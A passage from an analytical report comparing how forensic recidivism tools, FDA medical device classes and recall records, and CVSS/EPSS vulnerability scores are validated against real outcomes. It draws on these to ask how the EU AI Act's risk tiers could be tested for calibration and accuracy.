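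A high negative predictive value also depends on the base rate. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues tested a newer tool called OxRec, flagging anyone with an estimated two-year risk of at least 40%. The positive predictive value was 56%, and the negative predictive value was only 76%. These figures imply that about 43% of the whole group reoffended violently, so even with a useful tool, 24% of the people who weren't flagged did so.

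The newest work mostly extends the evidence to groups that earlier studies covered poorly. *Risk Tools Predict Recidivism for Men With Low Intellectual Ability* (2026) pooled studies of men with a history of sexual offending, because single studies typically had fewer than 20 reoffenders, and found that the tools did predict reoffending in this group. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, tested a Swedish tool, FoVOx, on 767 patients who left secure psychiatric care between 2014 and 2023, and also developed a version with more clinical information. Testing a tool on later patients in the same country is a good way to find out whether it still predicts well.

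Evidence is much thinner for very rare harms. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025) cites an earlier review that found that validation of most scales in this field was "in its infancy". Forensic psychology has studied prediction for decades but still has little evidence on its rarest outcomes, which are the closest parallel to the catastrophes that AI developers worry about.

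### The same score, different rates

A tool can rank people well by risk and still be wrong about how many of them will reoffend. *Testing the Static-99R as a risk screen* (Sandbukt, 2020) reports that the Static-99R has ranked men convicted of sexual offences reliably across settings and samples. But *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) found that the rate of reoffending at a given score varies across samples. Until then, researchers had studied the ranking closely but hardly looked at whether the rates were accurate or stable. This was a serious omission because *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* (Hanson, Thornton and colleagues, 2016) lists the ability to supply such rates among the tools' advantages.

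Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* describes a 2021 study by Lee and Hanson that separates the two questions with a logistic model:

log odds of reoffending = B0 + B1 × (score − 2)

B0 sets the reoffending rate for a man with the median score of 2, and B1 sets how fast the odds rise with each extra point. Lee and Hanson expected B0 to differ between samples and B1 to stay the same. Suppose each point multiplies the odds by 1.4. If 5% of men with a score of 2 reoffend in one prison system and 10% in another, the rates for men with a score of 6 are about 17% and 30%. The score ranks men in the same order in both systems, but an evaluator who used the first system's rates in the second would understate the risk for men with a score of 6 by almost half.

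Rates can differ because of how men enter a sample. If a prison sends its most worrying men to intensive treatment, they may be dangerous in ways the tool's ten items don't capture. Rates can also change over time, as victims report more offences, police solve more of them or legislators create new ones.

The Static-99R's developers responded by publishing separate norms, the tables that convert scores into expected rates, for different kinds of sample. They later revised the norms, dropping one large sample known as Bridgewater. *The 2015 Static-99R* reports that this substantially shrank the high-risk group and made its estimated rates less certain, and it offers alternative tables that keep the sample.

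Lee and Hanson updated the norms again using routine samples, which are close to a random selection of men in a correctional system. They had 7,224 men for the five-year rates but only 1,599 for the ten-year rates, and they extrapolated the rates for years 11 to 20, so the longest forecasts have the least evidence behind them. Those forecasts may matter most to a court considering indefinite detention.

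### Recalibration in England and Wales

In *Revalidation*, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the Ministry of Justice's tools on 81,258 people who started a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. They checked police records for offences over the next two years. The main tool for general reoffending, OGRS3, uses fixed facts such as age, sex and criminal record, and its developers built it with data from early 2002. It predicted that about 48.9% would reoffend, and 45.1% did. Its C-index, which is interpreted like an AUC, was 0.736, so it still ranked people well after 16 years.

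Craik and colleagues call OGRS3 well calibrated because they treat differences of less than about 25% in the odds as negligible. By the same standard, the tool for serious reoffending was slightly miscalibrated. It predicted that 1.70% of people would seriously reoffend, and 2.13% did. The gap is only 0.43 percentage points, but it amounts to a fifth of those who seriously reoffended, so a relative standard makes sense for rare harms. An AI regulator that allowed the same error in percentage points for every tier could miss most of the harm in a tier where harm was rare.

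OGRS3 was much less accurate for people who had already spent time in the community. The risk of reoffending falls with each month that someone goes without offending, but OGRS3 doesn't account for this. It overstated this group's reoffending by 13 to 17 points in its medium, high and very high bands. The Ministry of Justice had developed a successor, OGRS4/G, that counts offence-free months and was wrong by at most about 7 points in any band. Probation staff never received it because the service lacked the resources to introduce it, but statisticians use it to adjust the official reoffending figures, according to the ministry's *Technical guide to proven reoffending*.

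Errors of this kind now matter more. Thornden-Edwards (2026), in *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice*, explains that since 1 October 2026 the probation service has tied the intensity of supervision more closely to assessed risk, need and likelihood of reoffending. Active supervision stops for some people in the final third of their sentence but continues for those probation staff assess as most likely to reoffend. A tool that ignored offence-free months could keep people under supervision unnecessarily.

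The worst result was for OSP/C, which predicts contact sexual offences by men who have already committed a sexual offence. It predicted a rate of about 1.05%, but the actual rate was 2.16%. It also ranked the men by risk less accurately than in earlier research, with a C-index of 0.676 compared with 0.763.

In *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in a sample of 22,231 men. Laws passed in 2003 and 2015 had created offences such as inciting a child to sexual activity and sexual communication with a child, which men often commit online. The probation service counted these "indirect contact" offences as contact offences, but OSP/C was based on data from before they were common in criminal records. The tool still ranked men well by their risk of offences against adults (C-index 0.784) but poorly by their risk of indirect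 contact offences against children (0.596).

Emeagi and colleagues proposed a revised tool, OSP/DC, that predicts only direct contact offences. A second tool, OSP/IIC, covers both indirect contact offences and indecent images of children. The table shows the share of men in each band who reoffended within two years.

| Risk band | Old tool, all contact offences | Old tool, direct contact only | Revised tool, direct contact only |
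|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Medium | 1.39% | 0.59% | 0.58% |
| High | 2.22% | 1.44% | 1.57% |
| Very high | 4.31% | 3.78% | 3.81% |

Under the old definition of reoffending, men in the top band were about nine times as likely to reoffend as men in the bottom band. Narrowing the definition raises this to 29 times for the old tool and 25 times for the revised one. Almost all the improvement came from changing the outcome, as Emeagi and colleagues acknowledge. The narrower definition is reasonable because OSP/IIC still predicts the excluded offences. It predicted indirect contact offences better than both old tools in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data.

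HMPPS, the prison and probation service, adopted both revised tools. In its policy addendum to *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, it said that the gaps between predicted and actual rates had not compromised its use of risk bands. This is fair for direct contact offences, which the old bands separated well, but less convincing for the others. About 37 of the 7,467 men in the old low band committed a contact offence under the old definition, and only about 10 of them committed a direct one. So a low rating was poor evidence that a man wouldn't groom a child online, though staff also had other information about him.

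A tool can also be accurate overall but less accurate for particular groups. The static version of the ministry's tool for serious non-sexual violence predicted the overall rate to within 0.1 percentage points, but Craik and colleagues found that it understated the rate by about 1 point for Black people and 1.2 points for people of mixed ethnicity, and overstated it by about 0.3 points for women. The records contain only offences that led to a conviction or caution, so some of these differences could come from policing.

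Recalibration is often simple once the data exist. OxRec at first underestimated reoffending among people released from English prisons, and Beaudry and colleagues corrected this by updating the model. It takes longer to collect the outcomes and to persuade an agency to change the tool its staff use.

### What "high risk" means

On the old OSP/C, about 4% of men at "very high" risk committed a contact sexual offence within two years. On OGRS4's violence scale, the top band is for people with a predicted rate of at least 90%. Both numbers may be sensible for their purpose, but someone who hears only the label can't tell which one applies.

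Reoffending rates among people rated high-risk also differ widely between commonly used tools. On average, about 7% of people rated high-risk on the Static-99 reoffended per year, compared with about 22% on the VRAG, a tool for violence, and 41% on the HCR-20, which guides a clinician's judgement. Some of this gap comes from what researchers counted, since a violent incident on a hospital ward is easier to detect than a sexual offence that leads to a conviction. The rate in the high-risk group also rises with the rate in the rest of the sample, so people rated high-risk on the same tool reoffend at different rates in different hospitals.

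Clinicians and others interpret words such as "high" and "moderate" inconsistently. In the review by Fazel and colleagues, only 23% of the people whom sexual offence tools rated moderate or high risk went on to commit a sexual offence, yet a judge could reasonably take "high risk of sexual reoffending" to mean "more likely than not".

Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues (2017) tried to give the labels a common meaning in *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System*. Each of their five levels has a description of the people in it, an expected reoffending rate and a suitable response. For example, the State of Minnesota's *Supervision Standards Table* (2026) describes people at the top level as "virtually certain to reoffend", with an average reoffending rate of 90% and a range of 85% or higher. They receive long-term, intensive help and weekly monitoring. The expected result is that their risk will still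 be above average, although some will move down a level or two, and a few may move down further in old age.

The system can translate a tool's scores only if someone has measured the recidivism rate at each score. It is harder to apply to tools such as the HCR-20, where a professional decides the final rating. *Standardized risk levels for violent recidivism risk assessed with the HCR-20* explores a version of the levels for that tool. For sexual offences, the top level on the Static-99R is only "well above average", because a rate of 85% would greatly overstate the risk for nearly everyone.

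Common labels don't make tools agree about individuals. Kroner and Derrick (2022) point out that one person may have ratings from several tools, whose developers set their categories in different ways. The five-level system can standardize what each level means, but tools can still place the same person at different levels, as the Static-99R and the VRS-SO did.

AI regulators could borrow the idea of attaching a rate to each label. For example, a regulator could state that it expects 5 in 100 systems in its high tier to cause a serious incident each year without safeguards. The first estimates would probably be inaccurate, but people could check and correct them, which they can't do with the label "high" alone. A shared scale for the EU, Canada and the United States would be much harder to build, because their schemes don't define a common harm or a common period for counting it.

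### How far the comparison with AI holds

Forensic researchers have an unusually good record of outcomes. Craik and colleagues could look up 81,258 people in one national police database. But that record omits unreported offences, and convictions can take years to appear in it. Half of the sexual offence cases that ended in late 2022 had taken more than 769 days from offence to conviction. AI has no equivalent of a national conviction record, but it would still help to fix the outcome and the follow-up period in advance, as forensic researchers do, because this prevents researchers from choosing whichever definition makes the tiers look most accurate.

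Follow-up studies of AI systems would also have few cases to work with. If 2% of the 445 high-impact uses that US agencies reported for 2025 caused serious harm in a year, researchers would have about nine harmful cases to study. Forensic researchers deal with small samples by pooling studies that used the same tool. To pool AI studies, researchers would have to reclassify the systems under one scheme, because a "high-impact" use in the United States may not be "high-risk" in the EU.

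AI systems that share an underlying model are also not independent cases. A standard formula for the effective number of cases is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of systems, m is the number built on each model, and r is the correlation in harm between systems that share a model. If 400 systems run on ten models, 40 on each, and r is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 45 independent systems. Forensic tools can share flaws too, since the Ministry of Justice's other general and violence predictors use OGRS3 scores as inputs, as Statewatch's *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily* points out. But an error in OGRS3 only makes many ratings wrong at once, whereas an error in a shared AI model can also make many systems cause harm at once.

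People change slowly and mostly predictably. They grow older, and their risk falls as they stay out of trouble. A software update can raise or lower an AI system's risk overnight, so a year without incidents is little evidence about the risk of a system whose provider replaced its model last week. The lesson from OGRS3 is therefore more urgent for AI. A rating made at release will go out of date, and an assessor needs a rule for when to make a new one. Forensic reassessments can be scheduled by date, but an AI scheme would also have to require them when the model, data or customers change.

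Most forensic studies measure accuracy by whether a person reoffended, which is reasonable when one person can harm only so many others. This measure can mislead when applied to AI systems, because one system can harm far more people than another. Suppose that ten AI systems cause harm, nine of them to ten people each and one to 50,000. A tier that includes the nine but not the tenth covers 90% of the harmful systems, but those systems account for less than 0.2% of the people harmed. Researchers who test AI tiers therefore need to report both percentages, and a single disaster could reverse their conclusions.

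AI providers can also change a product or its description to meet the criteria for a lower tier. A man can't remove an earlier conviction to lower his Static-99R score, and Craik and colleagues say that such fixed facts typically have the strongest association with reoffending. The provider of a shift scheduler, however, can rewrite the product's intended purpose in an afternoon. If it also removes the worker ratings from the scheduler, the rule has worked and the product deserves the lower tier, but if it changes only the description, the tier will predict harm less well each time another provider does the same. Regulators should prefer criteria for lower tiers that are hard to meet without making the product safer.

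Fazel and colleagues found that violence risk tools had a negative predictive value of 91%, and this is the most dangerous forensic finding to apply to AI systems. The people in their low-risk groups had all been assessed and had scored low. The bottom tier of the EU AI Act also contains every system that isn't on a list, including those that nobody has examined, so the 91% figure is no evidence that this tier is safe.

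### The case against the comparison

A sceptic can object that the comparison is wrong. Forensic tools exist because nobody can run a person through a thousand possible futures and count the crimes, but engineers can do something close to that with software. For example, they can give a hiring tool 10,000 invented applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity, see whether its rankings change, and repair it if it discriminates. On this view, regulators should learn from product testing instead, because predicting an AI system's behaviour from its category, as an actuary would, ignores the best evidence available.

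The sceptic could add that a system, unlike a person, doesn't have a risk of its own. The harm a hiring tool does may depend on how many of its rejections a company's managers check. An assessor who assigns the tool a tier would then be predicting the behaviour of customers they have never met.

The first objection is a strong argument for testing individual systems, but regulators would still need tiers to decide which systems must undergo expensive tests. Testers can also miss what they don't think to look for. The developers of OSP/C tested it against real outcomes, but it failed because men began to commit offences that were rare in the developers' data. Users will also find new ways to cause harm with AI, and only follow-up after release can show whether the old tests still cover those harms.

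Reoffending rates vary among groups of people with the same Static-99R score, which suggests that the rates depend on the setting as well as the person. Forensic researchers responded by publishing different rates for different settings. AI researchers could do the same by following uses instead of products, for example by comparing companies that check an AI system's rejections with companies that don't. They would need records from the companies that deploy the systems, which a provider may not have.

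Nobody should transfer the forensic numbers to AI systems. An AUC of about 0.7 for violence tools is not evidence of how well the AI Act ranks hiring software. The case for borrowing the methods is much stronger, because the distinction between ranking and rates applies to any category used to predict harm. But follow-up studies of AI systems would need to be faster. The ministry published its check of OGRS3 22 years after the period its data came from, and few AI products will stay on the market unchanged for even two years.

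## Harm records for devices, software flaws and AI systems

Researchers can already compare the class of a medical device or software flaw with the harm that followed. Both records are imperfect, but unlike records of AI incidents, they also list the cases in which nothing went wrong.

### Medical device classes and recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I contains low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, class II moderate-risk ones such as powered wheelchairs, and class III high-risk ones such as implantable pacemakers. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show, usually with a clinical trial, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Most class II devices need only 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already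 on sale. Class I devices are usually exempt from formal testing.

The FDA also grades recalls by how much harm the fault could do. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA graded most serious. Eighty of the devices (71%) had 510(k) clearance, which involves a lighter review, 21 (19%) had premarket approval and 8 were exempt from review. The paper concluded that the 510(k) process needed reform. The figures don't show that high-risk devices are safer than moderate-risk ones, because far more devices go through 510(k) clearance than premarket approval.

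In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted every device that reached the market by either route from 2008 to 2017, recalled or not, and followed each one to the end of 2019.

| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 310 | 28,246 |
| Recalled at least once | 84 (27.1%) | 3,012 (10.7%) |
| Recalled in the most serious grade | 16 (5.2%) | 216 (0.8%) |
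| Estimated chance of a most serious recall within nine years | 5.8% | 0.9% |

Devices from the lighter route made up 93% of those with a recall of the most serious kind. But after adjusting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval were about seven times as likely to have such a recall as devices from the lighter route. The researchers had set out to test the hypothesis that devices from the lighter route were at higher risk.

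Devices that took the stricter route, premarket approval, are therefore riskier, but they are so few that they make up only 16 of the 232 devices (7%) with a recall of the most serious kind. Used alone to predict such recalls, the route would have an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. A small top tier can thus have a very high rate of harm but account for little of the total harm.

The result also depends on what counts as a device. Manufacturers can modify an approved device by filing a supplement to the original approval. According to Dubin and colleagues, some earlier studies that found the lighter route riskier had probably counted each supplement as a new device. One of those studies included nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval and found a 0.45% chance of a recall of the most serious kind. The table has 310 such devices and a 5.2% chance. AI researchers will have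 the same problem when they decide whether a new version of a chatbot is a new system.

The approval route is also an imperfect proxy for risk class. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, points out that 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices in the 2011 study belonged to class III. Adding them to the 21 with premarket approval raises the class III share of recalled devices from 19% to 30%. A study of AI tiers should record the tier a system belongs in as well as the procedure its provider followed.

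Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues mention a metal-on-metal hip implant that received only the middle recall grade but did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler in the most serious grade. Bayer withdrew its sterilisation device Essure without any formal recall. Devices with premarket approval also face more monitoring after release, which makes their faults easier to find and may account for part of the sevenfold gap. The treatment problem arises here too, because the clinical trials may have narrowed the gap by keeping some dangerous devices off the market.

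Medical devices change after they are approved. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 devices with premarket approval, for which manufacturers obtained 10,776 supplements, or approvals for modifications. Each extra supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Only 1.2% of the supplements were of a type that requires clinical data. The changes may not have caused the recalls, since heavily used devices could have more of both. Still, the association is a good reason to record updates in any study of AI systems.

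### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recall studies of AI devices can't compare the FDA's classes, because almost all the devices are in class II. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counts more than 878 class II AI devices authorised by March 2024. The studies can still show how much risk varies within a class.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

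In a similar study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. It was 2.1% for standalone software and 12.1% for software combined with hardware, a nearly sixfold difference that is wider than the gap in overall recall rates between the two approval routes. Some of this difference is expected because hardware adds ways to fail, and 43 recalls are too few for precise estimates. But a regulator who knew only the class of these devices would have missed most of the available information about their risk.

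Among the recalled devices, the problems most often reported were with usage, for instance when staff did not use the software as the manufacturer expected. A tier based on intended purpose, as in the EU AI Act, will not predict such problems well.

### How people score the severity of software flaws

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws that attackers could exploit. A rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker must log in first, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 or more "critical". FIRST, the organisation that maintains the system, stresses that the score measures severity, not risk.

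Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if answers vary as much as random ones.

| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker exploit it over a network? | Google Chrome | About 70% | 0.33 |
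| Can an attacker exploit it over a network? | Adobe Acrobat | About 60% | 0.21 |
| Must the victim do something? | Malicious code in a link | 76% | 0.25 |
| Must the victim do something? | Malicious code stored on a website | 58% | 0.02 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | About 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The raters disagreed about code stored on a website because the victim only has to visit the page, and some raters did not count a visit as an action by the victim. The official guidance does count it, but 30% of the participants had never read the guidance. On the last question, one participant remarked that "if you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". If raters split 60–40, two chosen at random would agree 52% of the time.

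One such answer can change a flaw's level. Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without logging in and without any action by the victim, and can read and alter a little data but not shut anything down. The CVSS formula scores the flaw 6.5 (medium) if the damage stays within the flawed component and 7.2 (high) if it can spread.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person gave four ratings, so if each rating had only a one-in-four chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one. Even so, in a study that compares different assessors, some of this instability would look like differences between them.

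Raters who used the official CVSS documents while scoring were more accurate, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts found troublesome, so agreement on the other questions may well be higher. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. Agreement statistics can hide this problem, because assessors who start with the tier they consider sensible and then pick answers to match could agree closely without applying the criteria.

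### Severity and likelihood

Even if raters agreed perfectly on a flaw's severity, they would not know whether attackers will use it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) separately estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers trained a machine-learning model on records of past attacks. The model uses 1,477 features, including the software's vendor, the flaw's age, published attack code and the CVSS answers, and updates its estimates daily.

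Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested the third version on about 192,000 published flaws. They used the scores from 1 December 2022 and recorded attacks over the next 30 days. The table shows what a security team would have achieved with different rules for choosing which flaws to repair.

| Rule | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of exploited flaws covered |
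|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS probability of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% |
| The same number of flaws, chosen by EPSS | About 15% | 90.4% |

Severity alone has some predictive value. Repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 means repairing 58% of flaws and covers 82% of the exploited ones, while repairing 58% at random would cover about 58%. By these figures, flaws that scored at least 7 were about three times as likely to be exploited as the rest. But companies typically repair only about 15% of their open flaws in a month, and at that level of effort, choosing flaws by EPSS covers nearly three times as many exploited flaws as choosing them by CVSS.

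The EPSS probabilities also closely matched the observed rates. The paper reports a Brier score of 0.016. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect. Low scores are easy to get when an event is rare, so comparing the score with a simple baseline is more informative than the raw number. A forecaster who gave every flaw the same 4% chance, roughly the rate that month, would have scored about 0.04, more than twice the EPSS score.

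Jacobs and colleagues tested a tool they had built. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports less favorable results for flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Fewer than 20% had an EPSS probability above 0.5 at any time before they were added to the list, and 22.4% still had no EPSS score when they were added. The paper concludes that EPSS may not reliably predict whether attackers will exploit a flaw.

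The two results are compatible because it is easier to predict that attackers will keep using a flaw than that they will start, and the first test included many flaws with a history of attacks. EPSS also can't score a flaw that nobody has published. A cut-off of 0.5 is a harsh test for rare events. If 1,000 flaws each have a 10% chance of exploitation, a perfect forecaster will score them all at 0.1, and the cut-off will miss all of the roughly 100 that attackers exploit. EPSS is therefore likely to save a team a lot of work but give little warning of the first attack.

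Severity and likelihood require different evidence. Attack counts can test a prediction that attackers will probably exploit a flaw next month, but they cannot test its severity, because a flaw that would let an attacker shut down a hospital is severe even if nobody ever exploits it. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), security teams often use both measures, and when two flaws are equally severe, they first repair the one more likely to be exploited.

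The AI Act's tiers look more like CVSS than EPSS. Gasiola and colleagues describe them as the product of an abstract risk assessment by the EU's legislators and the Commission. A hiring tool's tier comes from that assessment of a whole category of uses, and it doesn't change as complaints about the tool rise or fall. Regulators could keep the tiers as a judgement of severity and add a separate forecast of how likely each system is to cause harm, updated as evidence came in. EPSS's developers trained it on a public list of known flaws, including the great majority that nobody had exploited, and 6.4 million dated records of attacks, but AI regulators don't yet have an equivalent of either.

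### Sorting AI incidents into the EU's tiers

Lim, Park and Kim (2022), in *Review of the Validity and Rationality of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, applied the 2021 draft of the AI Act to accidents and other cases in which AI had caused public controversy, and asked whether the draft's measures would be valid and effective. This method can find gaps in the law, such as harmful systems that fall outside its listed uses. It can't show whether listed uses cause harm more often than others, because the sample includes only systems that have already caused trouble.

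Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *RiskNet*. They filtered 683 million records, mostly news articles, down to 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents. They then used software to group reports of the same event into 54,386 clusters, each of which should represent one incident. Each cluster received one of the Act's four risk levels.

A language model first proposed risk levels and other categories for 2,285 incidents. Two experts then independently reviewed each incident, and a third settled disagreements. The two experts' kappa was a respectable 0.74 across the labels, but both had started from the model's suggestions, which probably raised their agreement. The figure also covers easier labels as well as the risk level.

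The researchers then tested several language models against the experts' final labels. The best one matched the experts' risk level only 54% of the time, but matched their label for whether the risk arose before or after the system's release 94% of the time. The researchers used this model to label all 54,386 clusters. If it was equally accurate there, about 25,000 clusters have the wrong risk level, and a chart of incidents by tier would largely reflect the model's mistakes.

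The number of incidents is also uncertain. In a test on known cases, the software split 351 real incidents into 476 clusters. If it split incidents at the same rate throughout the full collection, the collection would contain about 40,000 incidents.

The labellers knew what had happened, which is a more basic problem that even perfect labels would not solve. For example, a criminal might use an ordinary speech generator to imitate a woman's grandson and steal her savings. The generator's intended purpose gives it transparency duties but would not normally make it high-risk. A labeller who reads about the theft may still label the incident "high" because the harm was grave. If labellers do this often, incidents in the higher tiers will look more harmful even if the Act sorts systems badly. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up about 12% of RiskNet's incidents, so the problem isn't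 limited to a few cases.

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating RiskNet's labels as legal judgements or its counts as a full measure of AI harm. RiskNet is more useful for finding examples of a particular kind of failure or studying how the press covers AI.

### Selective reporting and missing denominators

News coverage is a poor sample of AI harm. About two-thirds of RiskNet's incident reports came from a single commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, so its mix of incidents may differ substantially from the mix in Europe.

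Databases with human editors have gaps as well. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from two such databases and said that the incidents probably did not reflect the scope or frequency of real harms. The databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly, such as the loss of critical thinking. The researchers also had to assume the worst when a report left the outcome unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong.

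Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate of harm without the number of systems in use. In the invented example below, the high tier always has 60 serious incidents in a year and the low tier always has 40, and only the assumed number of systems in use changes.

| What is in use | High tier (60 incidents) | Low tier (40 incidents) | Tier that looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high-tier and 10,000 low-tier systems | 6 per 100 systems | 0.4 per 100 systems | High, by 15 times |
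| 20,000 high-tier and 5,000 low-tier systems | 0.3 per 100 systems | 0.8 per 100 systems | Low, by 2.7 times |
| As in the first row, but counting 100 million high-tier and 10 million low-tier decisions | 0.6 per million decisions | 4 per million decisions | Low, by 6.7 times |

The first and third rows describe the same systems. A high-tier system in that example is more likely to cause an incident in a year, but each of its decisions is less likely to cause one. A regulator choosing which providers to inspect would want the rate per system, while a person about to receive a decision would care more about the rate per decision.

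Selective reporting can distort the comparison further. Suppose journalists find half of the incidents in the high tier but only a tenth of those in the low tier, because they watch low-tier products less closely. The true numbers of incidents would then be 120 in the high tier and 400 in the low tier. In the first row, this would make the high tier 3 times as risky as the low tier, instead of 15 times.

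### Risks that companies disclosed in advance

Companies listed on US stock markets must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings are dated, so researchers can check whether a company mentioned a type of harm before it happened. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made this check for 1,901 AI incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, using 24 types of risk. A language model assigned the types, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples.

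| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Both before the incident and in the next filing | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only afterwards | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only beforehand | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for about 45% of incidents. The share was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% for harms to social systems, such as the information ecosystem. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

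The law largely explains this pattern. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a Turkish newspaper's losses may cost Alphabet's shareholders nothing. The filings can therefore be lawful and still be a poor guide to who will be harmed.

Even the 45% overstates how well companies foresaw incidents. Almost half of the valid matches that the researchers checked depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The study also included only companies that had at least one incident. It did not count warnings that weren't followed by an incident, so a company could get a perfect record by listing all 24 types of risk in every filing.

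Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures were associated with later breaches until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks regardless of their exposure. AI risk disclosures may be losing their value as warnings in the same way, since the share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

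Developers' technical documents have a similar gap. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risk, 96% had one identical to another card's. The rest focused on technical problems such as bias, while malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents in the AI Incident Database. The study compared overall proportions and did not match models to incidents, so it can't show whether models with longer lists of risks later caused more harm.

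### What the EU's records could supply

The AI Act will create two useful records. The first is of serious incidents, which providers of high-risk systems must report to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The second is an EU database in which providers must enter high-risk systems. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) lists this duty alongside risk management and conformity assessment.

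Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, so neither record can begin until the postponed high-risk rules apply. The first full calendar year of data will be 2028 for Annex III uses and 2029 for Annex I products. Early figures will also leave out many older systems because of the exemption for those already on the market.

The database could improve on news archives by listing high-risk systems and their intended purposes, including systems that never cause trouble. But the list wouldn't show how many organisations use each system or how many decisions it makes. The duty to register covers Annex III uses, so researchers will need other sources for medical devices and other Annex I products. Entries for police and migration systems will go in a section that the public can't see.

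The incident reports have a larger gap. They will come only from the high tier, so even a perfect set could not show whether high-risk systems cause more harm than the rest. Systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption will be in the database, but their providers will have no matching duty to report incidents. The reports also go to the authorities and not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. Authorities could make the reports much more useful by publishing yearly counts for each listed use and asking providers how many customers each system has.

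### A study that could test the tiers

A study of one kind of product would avoid many of these problems. Shift-scheduling software is a good candidate because the EU puts some schedulers in the high tier and others in the low tier, and because payroll records can reveal some of the harm. A labour inspectorate could run the study.

The inspectorate would first collect products of both kinds and have two assessors independently classify each one from the same facts. It would record the tiers, the date and the software version before looking at outcomes. Where the assessors disagreed, a third would choose the tier, but the inspectorate would keep the original two classifications to see whether disputed products cause an intermediate amount of harm.

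The study would then need data on where the products are used. Providers would list their customers, and a sample of workplaces would report how many shifts the software assigned each month. The unit of study would be one workplace using one product for a year, so a product with 500 customers would no longer count the same as one with 5.

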